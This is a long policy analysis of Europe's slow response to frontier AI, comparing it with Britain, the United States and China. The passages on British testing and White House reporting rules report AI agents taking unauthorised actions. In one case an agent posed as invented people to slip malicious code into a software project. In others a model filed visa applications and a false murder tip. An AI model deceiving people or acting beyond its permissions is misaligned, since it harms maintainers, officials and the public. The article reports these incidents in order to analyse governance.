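The order reinforced the EU's existing aim of AI sovereignty, which means being able to obtain, choose and control AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. Earlier in June, the Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's chip, cloud, AI and open-source industries. Some governments had also begun to replace American suppliers. Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved Microsoft off public-sector infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026).

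Controlling a frontier model is the expensive part. In July, the Commission estimated that building frontier capability in Europe would require hundreds of billions of euros, only some of it public money. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* lists two of the pledges in the Commission's plan, worth €300 million together, or about $342 million. Meta alone expects to invest about $125 billion this year:

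$342 million ÷ $125 billion ≈ 0.3%

These pledges are only part of EU spending, but even ten times their total would be less than 3% of one American company's investment. The German Marshall Fund calls full technological sovereignty "neither achievable nor a practical policy goal" and expects Europe to use its own systems mainly for national security data.

Having a choice of models is cheaper, and it helped in 2026, when the Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. A second American supplier offers limited protection, though, because the US government can restrict both, as it showed with GPT-5.6. Open models are safer in this respect, since nobody can remotely switch off a copy that runs on a European computer. But they are less capable, and many of the best are Chinese.

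The European Commission's immediate plans concern access to restricted models. The *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026, with criteria for which European organisations should get them and steps to take if a company or foreign government cuts off access. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states. The Blueprint will not place new duties on AI companies, so it will depend on their cooperation. The Action Plan also includes an EU capacity for evaluating models, which could give companies the technical counterpart that Europe lacked in April, but the Commission does not expect to set it up until 2027.

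## Why technical warnings have led to little political action

European officials waited five months to test Claude Mythos, but they did not need the model itself to learn that AI was advancing quickly. Researchers and AI companies had been telling them so for years. A warning like this leads to political action only if

1. it reaches someone with the power to act
2. that person believes it
3. they rank it above other matters that need their time and money
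4. the people whose agreement they need support the same remedy.

Several steps lie between a technical warning and political action, and failure at any one of them is enough to prevent action. A prime minister may believe that AI is dangerous and still do nothing, because a war seems more urgent or because advisers disagree about what to do.

Some warnings about AI do lead to political action. In the Grok scandal, for example, the harm was plain and a ban was the obvious remedy, so lawmakers added one to the AI Omnibus. Warnings about frontier models are harder to act on, because most of the feared harm lies in the future and experts disagree about how large it is and what to do about it.

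### What European leaders heard

In May 2023, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They wanted the world to give the risk of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Commission President von der Leyen repeated their words four months later, in September, as AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recounts. In the same speech, she proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the United Nations' climate panel.

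More warnings followed in 2026. That spring, the European Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on Mythos, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. At an AI summit in Dublin in October, a co-founder of Google DeepMind called the recent incidents with AI agents "early warning shots" (The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026)).

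The heads of government are harder to assess as a group. Many had heard such warnings individually, and Emmanuel Macron had hosted a world summit on AI in Paris in February 2025. But António Costa, the president of the European Council, wrote in November 2026 that he believed the EU's 27 leaders had never discussed AI's opportunities and effects together.

Leaders also heard more from AI companies than from their own experts. The AI Office now tracks frontier AI itself. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026, three days after the leaders met in Dublin, the office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society.

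### Von der Leyen's remark and the scientists' letter

Von der Leyen's remark that officials now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, not 2050, is the clearest sign that a European leader believed the warnings. She made it on 20 May in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), while arguing that the EU should be able to change its spending plans faster. She complained that 90% of the budget was committed from the start and that the flexible part was worth less than 4%. She cited AI, along with storms and heatwaves, as an example of a change that nobody could plan for seven years ahead, but she drew no conclusion about safety or regulation.

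On 10 November 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen to withdraw a remark about AI (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). They called it unscientific. According to *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, the Commission had disclosed after a lengthy process that the remark relied on statements by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The scientists dismissed these statements as marketing. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatures.

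A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI for the following year (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That is a fair reading of the speech, since von der Leyen had said "approach" rather than "reach".

The scientists were right to object to her sources, because a government that bases its view of AI on the people who sell it cannot tell when they exaggerate. But the substance of her remark has proved more accurate than the criticism. Test scores had risen steeply by November 2026, but even the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so "approach" remains the better word.

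### Most forecasters expected too little

Ministers who sought advice on AI in 2025 would have heard contradictory views. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers regarded AI companies' talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as marketing spin. An official could therefore discount the warnings without being careless.

The forecasting record supports this more charitable view. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

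Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. The best score reached 94% in September.

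Officials in Brussels and Berlin therefore made much the same mistake as nearly everyone else, so disbelief alone can't explain why Europe would be slower than other places. Todd's results also weaken the case made by the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen, because the executives they dismissed were more accurate than the independent forecasters. But 18 months is a short period, and executives who were roughly right about test scores and revenue could still be wrong about AGI.

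Some politicians believed the warnings but did little about the risks. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said in a speech that machines now surpassed humans in intelligence (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*). If he meant it, one might expect Germany to have quickly built a team to test those machines, but it still had no AI safety or security institute in late 2025.

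The Commission responded to its own expectation of rapid AI progress mainly by planning investment. In its AI Continent Action Plan, a 2025 programme for data centres, skills and wider use of AI, it said it expected the next frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI. Leaders who hear that AI will soon be very powerful can conclude that it needs close supervision or that Europe must get more of it quickly. Until 2026, European leaders mostly drew the second conclusion. In September of that year, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models, which means controlling how fast they advance.

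### What competed for attention

The EU treaties require the European Council to meet twice every six months, which amounts to at least 14 regular meetings in the 44 months between the release of GPT-4 and the Dublin meeting. Leaders also held emergency sessions. They had time to discuss AI but used it for other subjects.

Many of those subjects were urgent. Russia was waging war on an EU neighbour, the United States was threatening tariffs, and European governments were trying to rebuild their armed forces. The *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* opens with the words "Europe is in a fight". Her priorities for the year included European defence, a 19th package of sanctions against Russia and a faster end to imports of Russian fossil fuels, according to EUbusiness (2025). It is hard to argue that she should have put testing AI models ahead of these.

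European voters wanted rules for AI but weren't alarmed by it, so they gave politicians little reason to change their priorities. In a Eurobarometer survey that the Commission published in February 2025, 84% of respondents agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency, and more than 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively. In the EU's regular opinion poll in autumn 2024, respondents most often named the war in Ukraine and immigration as the most important issues facing the Union.

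These polls are limited evidence of opinion on frontier models, because their AI questions concerned the workplace and people answered them long before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers. Opinion may have shifted since. But for most of the period in which Europe was slow to respond, a head of government could ignore frontier AI without losing votes over it.

Competing priorities explain why leaders have neglected AI better than they explain the lack of testing teams. Only heads of government can decide the EU's position on Ukraine, which leaves them little time for other issues. But a digital minister, who spends less time on the war, can set up a team to study AI models with a modest budget.

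### The Dublin summit

The meeting on 13 November 2026 was the EU leaders' first devoted to AI. Costa wrote in his invitation that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that he gave the rapid pace of AI development as the reason.

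*Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes how Costa divided the discussion into two parts. The leaders would first discuss competitiveness and sovereignty, and how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI. They would then discuss risks, safety and security, and what Europe could contribute to international rules for advanced AI.

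Each part had an outside speaker. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had lobbied against binding rules for models in 2023, joined the discussion of competitiveness. Hinton joined the session on AI's effects on society (EconoTimes, *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin*, 2026). He had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control the technology, so the leaders can't claim that they were not warned.

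The summit's agenda soon widened beyond AI. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, asked to discuss who should represent Europe in peace talks on Ukraine, and Costa agreed on 5 November, two days after he sent the invitations. Two American envoys then arrived in Dublin to meet President Volodymyr Zelensky after talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. On the morning of the summit, Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026) predicted that the dispute over Europe's envoy would dominate.

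Security worries in Europe added to the distraction. Carolan describes a cyberattack on supermarket refrigerators, hoax bomb threats that disrupted dozens of flights, and another threat that, a week before the summit, took Ireland's national broadcaster off the air for more than an hour. In October SpaceX had slowed Ukraine's drones, which left Ukraine and its allies seeking a replacement for Elon Musk's satellite network.

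The table sets out the results, mostly from Xinhua's account.

| Subject | Result on 13 November | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine peace talks | A European team of EU institutions, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland | Financing for Ukraine, at the European Council on 26–27 November |
| Investment in technology | Von der Leyen put the need at €500 billion or more | A financing proposal at the leaders' next meeting |
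| European technology companies | Support for more investment and less dependence | A meeting of company leaders in Paris on 2 December |
| AI safety and governance | Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation | Another discussion in February 2027 |
| AI's effects on society | A first exchange of views | The EU's 2027 Social Summit |

The leaders settled nothing that day except on Ukraine, and even there the European Council's summary called the team a proposal. Follow-up on the economic side of AI came within weeks, but follow-up on AI governance came only after about three months, long enough for the best models to gain 3 or 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

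It would be unfair to call the summit a failure for this reason. Leaders use informal meetings like this one to exchange views, not to adopt formal conclusions, and three months is not long for 27 governments to prepare a position. Still, the order of business matches how European leaders had treated AI since the Draghi report, first as an economic opportunity that Europe was missing and second as a danger.

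Carolan traces this order to the political programme around the summit. The Council had declared 2026 the EU's "Year of Competitiveness", and Ireland, which chaired its meetings in the second half of the year, had made simpler regulation central to its plans. Industry speakers dominated Ireland's own AI summit in October, and no civil society organisation was on the agenda.

### No agreed remedy

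By the autumn of 2026, the Commission's leadership had heard the warnings, largely believed them and made time to discuss them. On 4 September, von der Leyen gathered senior officials at a palace outside Brussels to prepare her annual speech to Parliament, and AI dominated the discussion. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens and the EU's envoy for AI in industry, explained the economic benefits, and others raised the risks. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the account in The New York Times, which interviewed more than 20 lawmakers, technologists and policy experts.

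The commissioners then considered tougher rules but worried about the economic and geopolitical damage if no other government followed. This fear of regulating alone had grown because the United States was now openly hostile to such rules. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who chairs the AI Act's Scientific Panel, told the newspaper that "there are no adults in this room". By late September the commissioners had reached no conclusion.

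People who agreed that Europe should do more still recommended quite different things:

- **Enforce the existing law harder.** Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, criticised the Commission over the pace of enforcement of the AI Act and the resources it had provided. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, covers the dispute. The Commission could act on this criticism without a new law or anyone's consent abroad.
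- **Watch AI together with other countries.** Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed their initiative, and the EU backed it.
- **Get promises from the companies.** On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*.
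- **Prepare to slow development down.** In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible if it became necessary. They addressed the US government, as Fortune (2026) reported, because that is where most of the power to slow AI lies.

The Finnish-Norwegian proposal would partly achieve what von der Leyen suggested in 2023. It has wide support, but the backing of the countries with the most advanced AI companies matters more than the number of signatures. President Trump called the risks of AI a "hoax" and told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. Without American backing, a monitoring body would have to ask the companies for access to their models, as ENISA did with Mythos.

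It could still help twenty-two countries share test results and hire specialists whom few of them could afford alone, and a warning from an international body would be harder to dismiss as marketing than one from a chief executive. Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations. By late November, according to Uuk, Brussels was looking at the prospects for a global deal after the US midterm elections.

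An earlier episode suggests that a warning is much easier to act on when a remedy is ready. In 2025 a group of AI experts urged von der Leyen to resist last-minute attacks on the code of practice for general-purpose models (ALLAI's *Open Letter*). The code was already written and the Act already imposed the duties behind it, so she only had to hold firm. The Commission endorsed the code and might well have done so without the letter, but the experts were asking for a decision that one institution could take within weeks.

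The lack of an agreed remedy is a good explanation for why Europe adopted no new rules for frontier models in 2026. It doesn't explain the small size of the AI Safety unit or the absence of national institutes, since hardly anyone argued that Europe should know less about these models. More likely, nobody with a budget considered the unit and the institutes important enough.

### The case for waiting

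The steps above treat inaction as a failure. Some people think Europe was right not to rush, for several independent reasons.

The oldest explanation is the Collingridge dilemma. Governments at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, changing it is expensive. When cars were new in 1900, for example, a city could have planned its streets differently at little cost, but nobody foresaw the traffic. Now that the traffic is obvious, rebuilding the city is impractical.

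Advocates of waiting argue that a law written too early can fail to cover later technology. The 2021 draft of the AI Act did not address general-purpose models, and a law written for chatbots in 2024 might not have covered the agents of 2026.

Kris Shrishak and Abeba Birhane, two researchers in Ireland who signed the letter to von der Leyen, argue that speculation about AGI makes governments spend money on the wrong things. They point out that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of all electricity in 2024, while the environmental agency was warning that the country would miss its 2030 climate target. If AGI is a sales pitch, it will have left Europeans with higher emissions and less money for other things.

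AlgorithmWatch considers the talk of extinction a successful strategy by the AI industry, because politicians who worry about the end of humanity pay less attention to harms that AI has already caused. On this view, an official who works on biased hiring software rather than the risk of models escaping human control has the right priorities.

Others accept that AI is important but reject the idea that Europe is losing a race. They criticise "Europe 2031", a widely discussed scenario written as a short novel. Its main character, a Commission official, slowly realises that the EU has misjudged how fast AI is advancing. By 2031 the EU depends on American systems, Washington restricts access to them, and ASML is almost the only leverage Europe has left.

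Orlowski, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, objects in *Running the Wrong Race* that the scenario adopts Silicon Valley's picture of progress, in which ever larger models advance along a single track. If that picture is right, Europe can only copy the United States or become irrelevant. Orlowski thinks there are many races. Europe is behind on frontier models but has strengths in robotics, industrial AI, healthcare and semiconductors. He would let groups of member states lead where they are strongest, much as countries choose which optional European Space Agency programmes to join. A government that follows his advice doesn't have to respond to every new model from California.

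### Why waiting is easier to defend for some measures than others

The second half of the Collingridge dilemma, that technologies become harder to control as they become entrenched, is a reason not to wait. European hospitals, banks and ministries are building American models into their work, which makes it harder each year to switch suppliers or impose conditions. Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct later, rather than wait until the facts were in.

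A government that plans for slow AI progress because forecasts are unreliable is also relying on a forecast. Nobody knows when or whether AGI will arrive, but most forecasters underestimated progress in the 18 months that Todd examined.

How much uncertainty should delay a decision depends on what the decision costs. Suppose there is a probability *p* that AI becomes dangerous or indispensable before a government that waits could catch up. Acting now is worthwhile if

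*p* × benefit of having acted > cost of acting

In an example with invented numbers, a team to test models costs 1 and brings a benefit of 20 if the bad case happens, while a large data-centre programme costs 40 and brings a benefit of 100 in the same case. The team is worth its cost if the probability of the bad case, *p*, is above 1 ÷ 20 = 5%, and the programme only if *p* is above 40 ÷ 100 = 40%. A sceptic who puts *p* at 10% should set up the team at once and hold off on the data centres.

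*AI Preparedness*, a study by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), applies the same idea to actual policies. It warns that governments that wait for clarity may lose their chance to act. The study assessed how more than 40 proposals would perform in five possible futures, from one in which progress levels off to one in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. It kept 20 that did well in all five and rated six of these very urgent, including AI-assisted cyber defence, research on AI safety, and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay.

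The ratings are the evaluators' own judgements, and some of the 20 options, such as a single European capital market, are very hard to achieve. CFG also insists that governments should adopt the options together, because each depends on others. That seems too strict, because a ministry can benefit from having a few people who understand AI models even if nobody builds a jointly run European laboratory for frontier AI, which would need an enormous amount of computing power.

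The critics of haste agree on this narrower point with those who want Europe to move faster. Orlowski agrees with "Europe 2031" that the EU fails to turn its announcements into funded action, and he writes that public institutions can't govern systems they lack the capacity to understand. The scientists who objected to von der Leyen's remark asked her to examine the companies' claims and seek impartial evidence. To do that properly, she would need experts who had tested the models themselves.

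## Testing the explanations against the United Kingdom, the United States and China

Most of the explanations so far rest on Europe's own record, and several would sound plausible for any slow government. Comparing Europe with other governments helps to separate them. If a cause specific to the EU slowed its response, governments without that cause should have made the same kind of response sooner. For example, if the need for agreement among 27 countries held up binding rules on frontier models, Britain should have had such rules sooner, because it needs only its own Parliament's approval. Britain's early start on testing models doesn't settle that question, since testing doesn't require a law.

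### Britain: early testing, no law

Britain depends on American AI models much as France and Germany do, although Google DeepMind, owned by the American company Alphabet, is based in London. A British government with a majority in Parliament can legislate very quickly, as when the Coronavirus Act 2020 passed in six days.

Within eight months of GPT-4's release, Britain had funded a small taskforce on large AI models and turned it into an institute, without needing an act of Parliament. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023, six weeks after the release. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In November 2023, when Sunak hosted the first international AI safety summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

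The institute used an allowance to pay more than civil-service scales permitted. In 2025 it advertised its most senior technical posts at £145,000 a year, made up of a normal salary of about £69,000 and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000. After British tax, that leaves roughly £89,000, close to the top salary the EU's AI Office was offering, on which staff would pay little tax. Britain's early start and openness to foreign applicants therefore explain its faster hiring better than pay does.

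Access to models took longer. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access, but it was a year before Anthropic said it had given the institute a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to test before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 government researchers were receiving Anthropic's systems at several stages of development, along with information about its internal security. Britain therefore gained access to a model about 15 months after GPT-4's release, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Claude Mythos about 42 months after it.

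The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for access. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that AISI could compare Mythos with older models because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023. Some of the tests require a model to break into a system to find hidden text, and others require it to carry out a simulated multi-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the first kind and significant improvement on the second.

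These tests gave British officials their own estimate of how fast the danger was growing. AISI measures how long a cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* simulations. The change makes a large difference over a year:

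2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, though AISI couldn't yet tell whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump. Officials in Brussels had Anthropic's briefings but no way to check them.

Government testing has its own dangers. Ticong reports that in 122 test runs, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent posed as several invented people to persuade the person in charge of a public software project to accept malicious code. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the tests did not reflect normal use. A new European testing team would need to contain the agents it tests, as well as recruit good researchers.

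### How secure Britain's access is

AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had let AISI test Mythos 5 and both models were restricted to selected American organisations.

Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The US government dropped the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the restriction lasted 17 days and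 concludes that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted.

Britain is therefore exposed to the same American decisions as the EU. But it already had a working relationship to restore, which may be why its access was interrupted for only 17 days, while ENISA waited five months for its first access to Mythos.

### Britain's missing law

Britain still has no law on frontier AI. Before it won a large majority in July 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. More than two years later, ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

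On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to consider AI incidents and near misses as part of an existing cybersecurity bill. The details were still undecided.

The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, to require incident reports, and to restrict or halt a model's use. The AI Act gives the Commission all three powers for general-purpose models, although its definition of a serious incident is narrow and the Commission has yet to order a restriction.

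Britain could have legislated without consulting 26 other governments, but it didn't, which is strong evidence against the idea that EU procedure is the main obstacle to binding rules. Defenders of the British approach usually argue that companies share more with an institute that can't punish them. Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 weakens that argument, though one refusal doesn't show that a legal power would have worked better.

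### The United States: quick orders and no general law

The US federal government has acted quickly several times without Congress passing a general AI law. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, using a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EU's AI Act took much longer to pass, but a new Commission president can't repeal it alone.

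Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 sets up voluntary testing of frontier models before release and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But ten days later, and only three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the Commerce Department issued its export order against Anthropic. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

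The order shows how fast a government can act under a broad power already in law. American officials lifted the controls 18 days later, so the order isn't evidence that they had a better plan.

The White House moved quickly again in October. Anthropic reported that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing, and Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had also submitted a false tip about a murder. On 9 October, a day after the company contacted the State Department, Trump's AI task force announced that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement named no penalties. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, not a law.

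EU law already required companies to report serious incidents or face fines. But within a day the White House had told companies what it expected, while the Commission was still asking them questions in November.

Washington is taking longer over more fundamental decisions. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a study of cybersecurity, control of the models, and biological and other dual-use risks (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

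Congress has two draft AI bills, neither of which has become law. The House of Representatives draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a stricter version, which would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws.

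### How long the state laws took

Three American states have passed laws on frontier models. The fairest starting point for comparing the EU with them is June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted the first AI Act draft that took full account of such models.

| Law | First bill or draft | Final approval | Duties begin | Months from bill to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
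| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2025 or later | July 2026 | January 2027 | At most 24 |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | June 2023 | May 2024 | August 2025 | 26 |

The Illinois figure is a maximum because the legislature that passed the bill first met in January 2025. California's figure of 12 months is somewhat low because it leaves out an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 after companies warned that it would harm innovation. Counting from its introduction, California took 23 months.

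The EU's 26 months are therefore broadly comparable, and its duties for frontier models began five months before California's. But the EU took much longer to make its duties enforceable. The Commission had to wait 27 months after the Act's final approval before it could enforce them, while California's attorney general could seek penalties from January 2026, three months after the governor signed SB 53.

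The state laws are also narrower. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and its main duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

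SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a model itself. A shorter law with fewer powers is easier to pass and needs fewer officials, which partly explains California's speed.

### China: fast rules for a different problem

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than a month after GPT-4's release. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, came out in July and took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft and five months after GPT-4's release.

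The agency had a head start from its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and machine-written text. Those rules had taken a year and came into force in January 2023. The agency could also issue the new measures with six other government bodies, without a vote in a legislature.

The Interim Measures mainly control what AI services tell the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", use lawful training data and protect personal information. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with politically sensitive questions. Chinese officials therefore had early access to the models on their market, but used it largely to check for forbidden speech.

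China's generative AI measures don't require tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or whether humans could lose control of it. The country's national cybersecurity standards committee discussed both risks in a framework in September 2024, but the framework is not binding. The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't cover models that a company keeps for internal use. The AI Act has a similar weakness, probably because of its basis in product-safety law, while China's came about through rules on public speech.

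Industrial competition influenced the Chinese rules too. The April draft made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. The final version requires only "effective measures" to improve the data and drops the three-month limit. China has also been slow with broader legislation. The government put a general AI law on its agenda in 2023 but had not passed one by the end of 2025.

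### Predictions and results

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what these governments did.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| EU lawmaking takes too long | Governments with simpler procedures get binding frontier rules sooner | Mostly wrong. Britain and Congress have passed none, and California's duties began after the EU's |
| The AI Act grew out of product law | Laws with other origins cover models that are not for sale | Mixed. SB 53 covers them, but China's measures don't |
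| Leaders fear falling behind competitors | Countries that are ahead regulate more | Wrong for the US federal government, and China softened its rules too |
| Too few staff, slow budgets, divided responsibility | A government with flexible hiring and one chain of command builds a testing team sooner | Right for Britain |
| Dependence on American companies | Other dependent governments also get models late | Wrong for Britain until September 2026, when the White House interrupted its access |
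| Leaders did not act on warnings | Governments that heard the same warnings are equally slow | Wrong for Britain on testing, but right on legislation |

Fear of competition may have weakened rules everywhere, including in Europe, even though the prediction based on it was wrong. But it can't explain why Europe would be slower than the United States, where companies and politicians made much the same argument against SB 1047.

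Dependence may also have worsened Europe's access without being enough to cause the delay. Britain depended on the same companies but tested models years earlier, so it must have had some other advantage. Staffing is the best-supported explanation, but the evidence for it comes from only one country.

### Where the cases mislead

Britain differs from the EU in more than having a single government. It belongs to a close intelligence alliance with the United States, works in English, and has a large pool of AI researchers around DeepMind and its universities. Anthropic and the US government may have trusted AISI for reasons like these, which the EU could not reproduce by changing its hiring rules. The institute also owed a good deal to Sunak's personal interest in AI, and a different prime minister might not have created it.

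France created its testing institute more than a year after Britain, and Germany took even longer, so having a single government is not enough to ensure a quick response. National governments were therefore responsible for some of what looks like the EU's failure.

California is a poor comparison for the EU, a union of 27 countries, because it has one governor, one legislature and about 39 million people. The US federal government is closer in scale, and Congress has done less on frontier AI than the European Parliament and Council. China's speed is hard to copy because it depends on an agency that faces no independent parliament or courts, and few Europeans would want their rules on speech made that way.

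The four governments are also unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using primary legal texts from 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. It records what each text requires and whether it is binding. The paper counts France's Mistral as below the frontier because the company's estimated training computation is below California's threshold.

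Only 22% of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the EU, no government in the sample placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Like the British body, nearly all the bodies that test models had no power to act on the results. The study is a working paper, and its count of legal provisions is weak evidence of how well governments enforce them. Still, its 20 cases are better evidence than the three here that binding rules on frontier models are rare.

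### European delays and shared ones

Governments in general have therefore been slow to adopt binding rules for frontier AI, and Europe has been quicker than most. Governments everywhere struggle to decide what such rules should require, and companies resist some of them. Even the governments that acted fastest relied mainly on older powers, such as export controls in the United States and internet regulation in China.

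The long wait between adopting those rules and enforcing them is more particular to Europe. New York allowed about a year and Illinois about five months before their laws took effect, while the EU allowed more than two years before the Commission could use its powers. Part of that difference is reasonable because the AI Act covers far more and the AI Office had to start from nothing, but lawmakers chose how long the wait would be.

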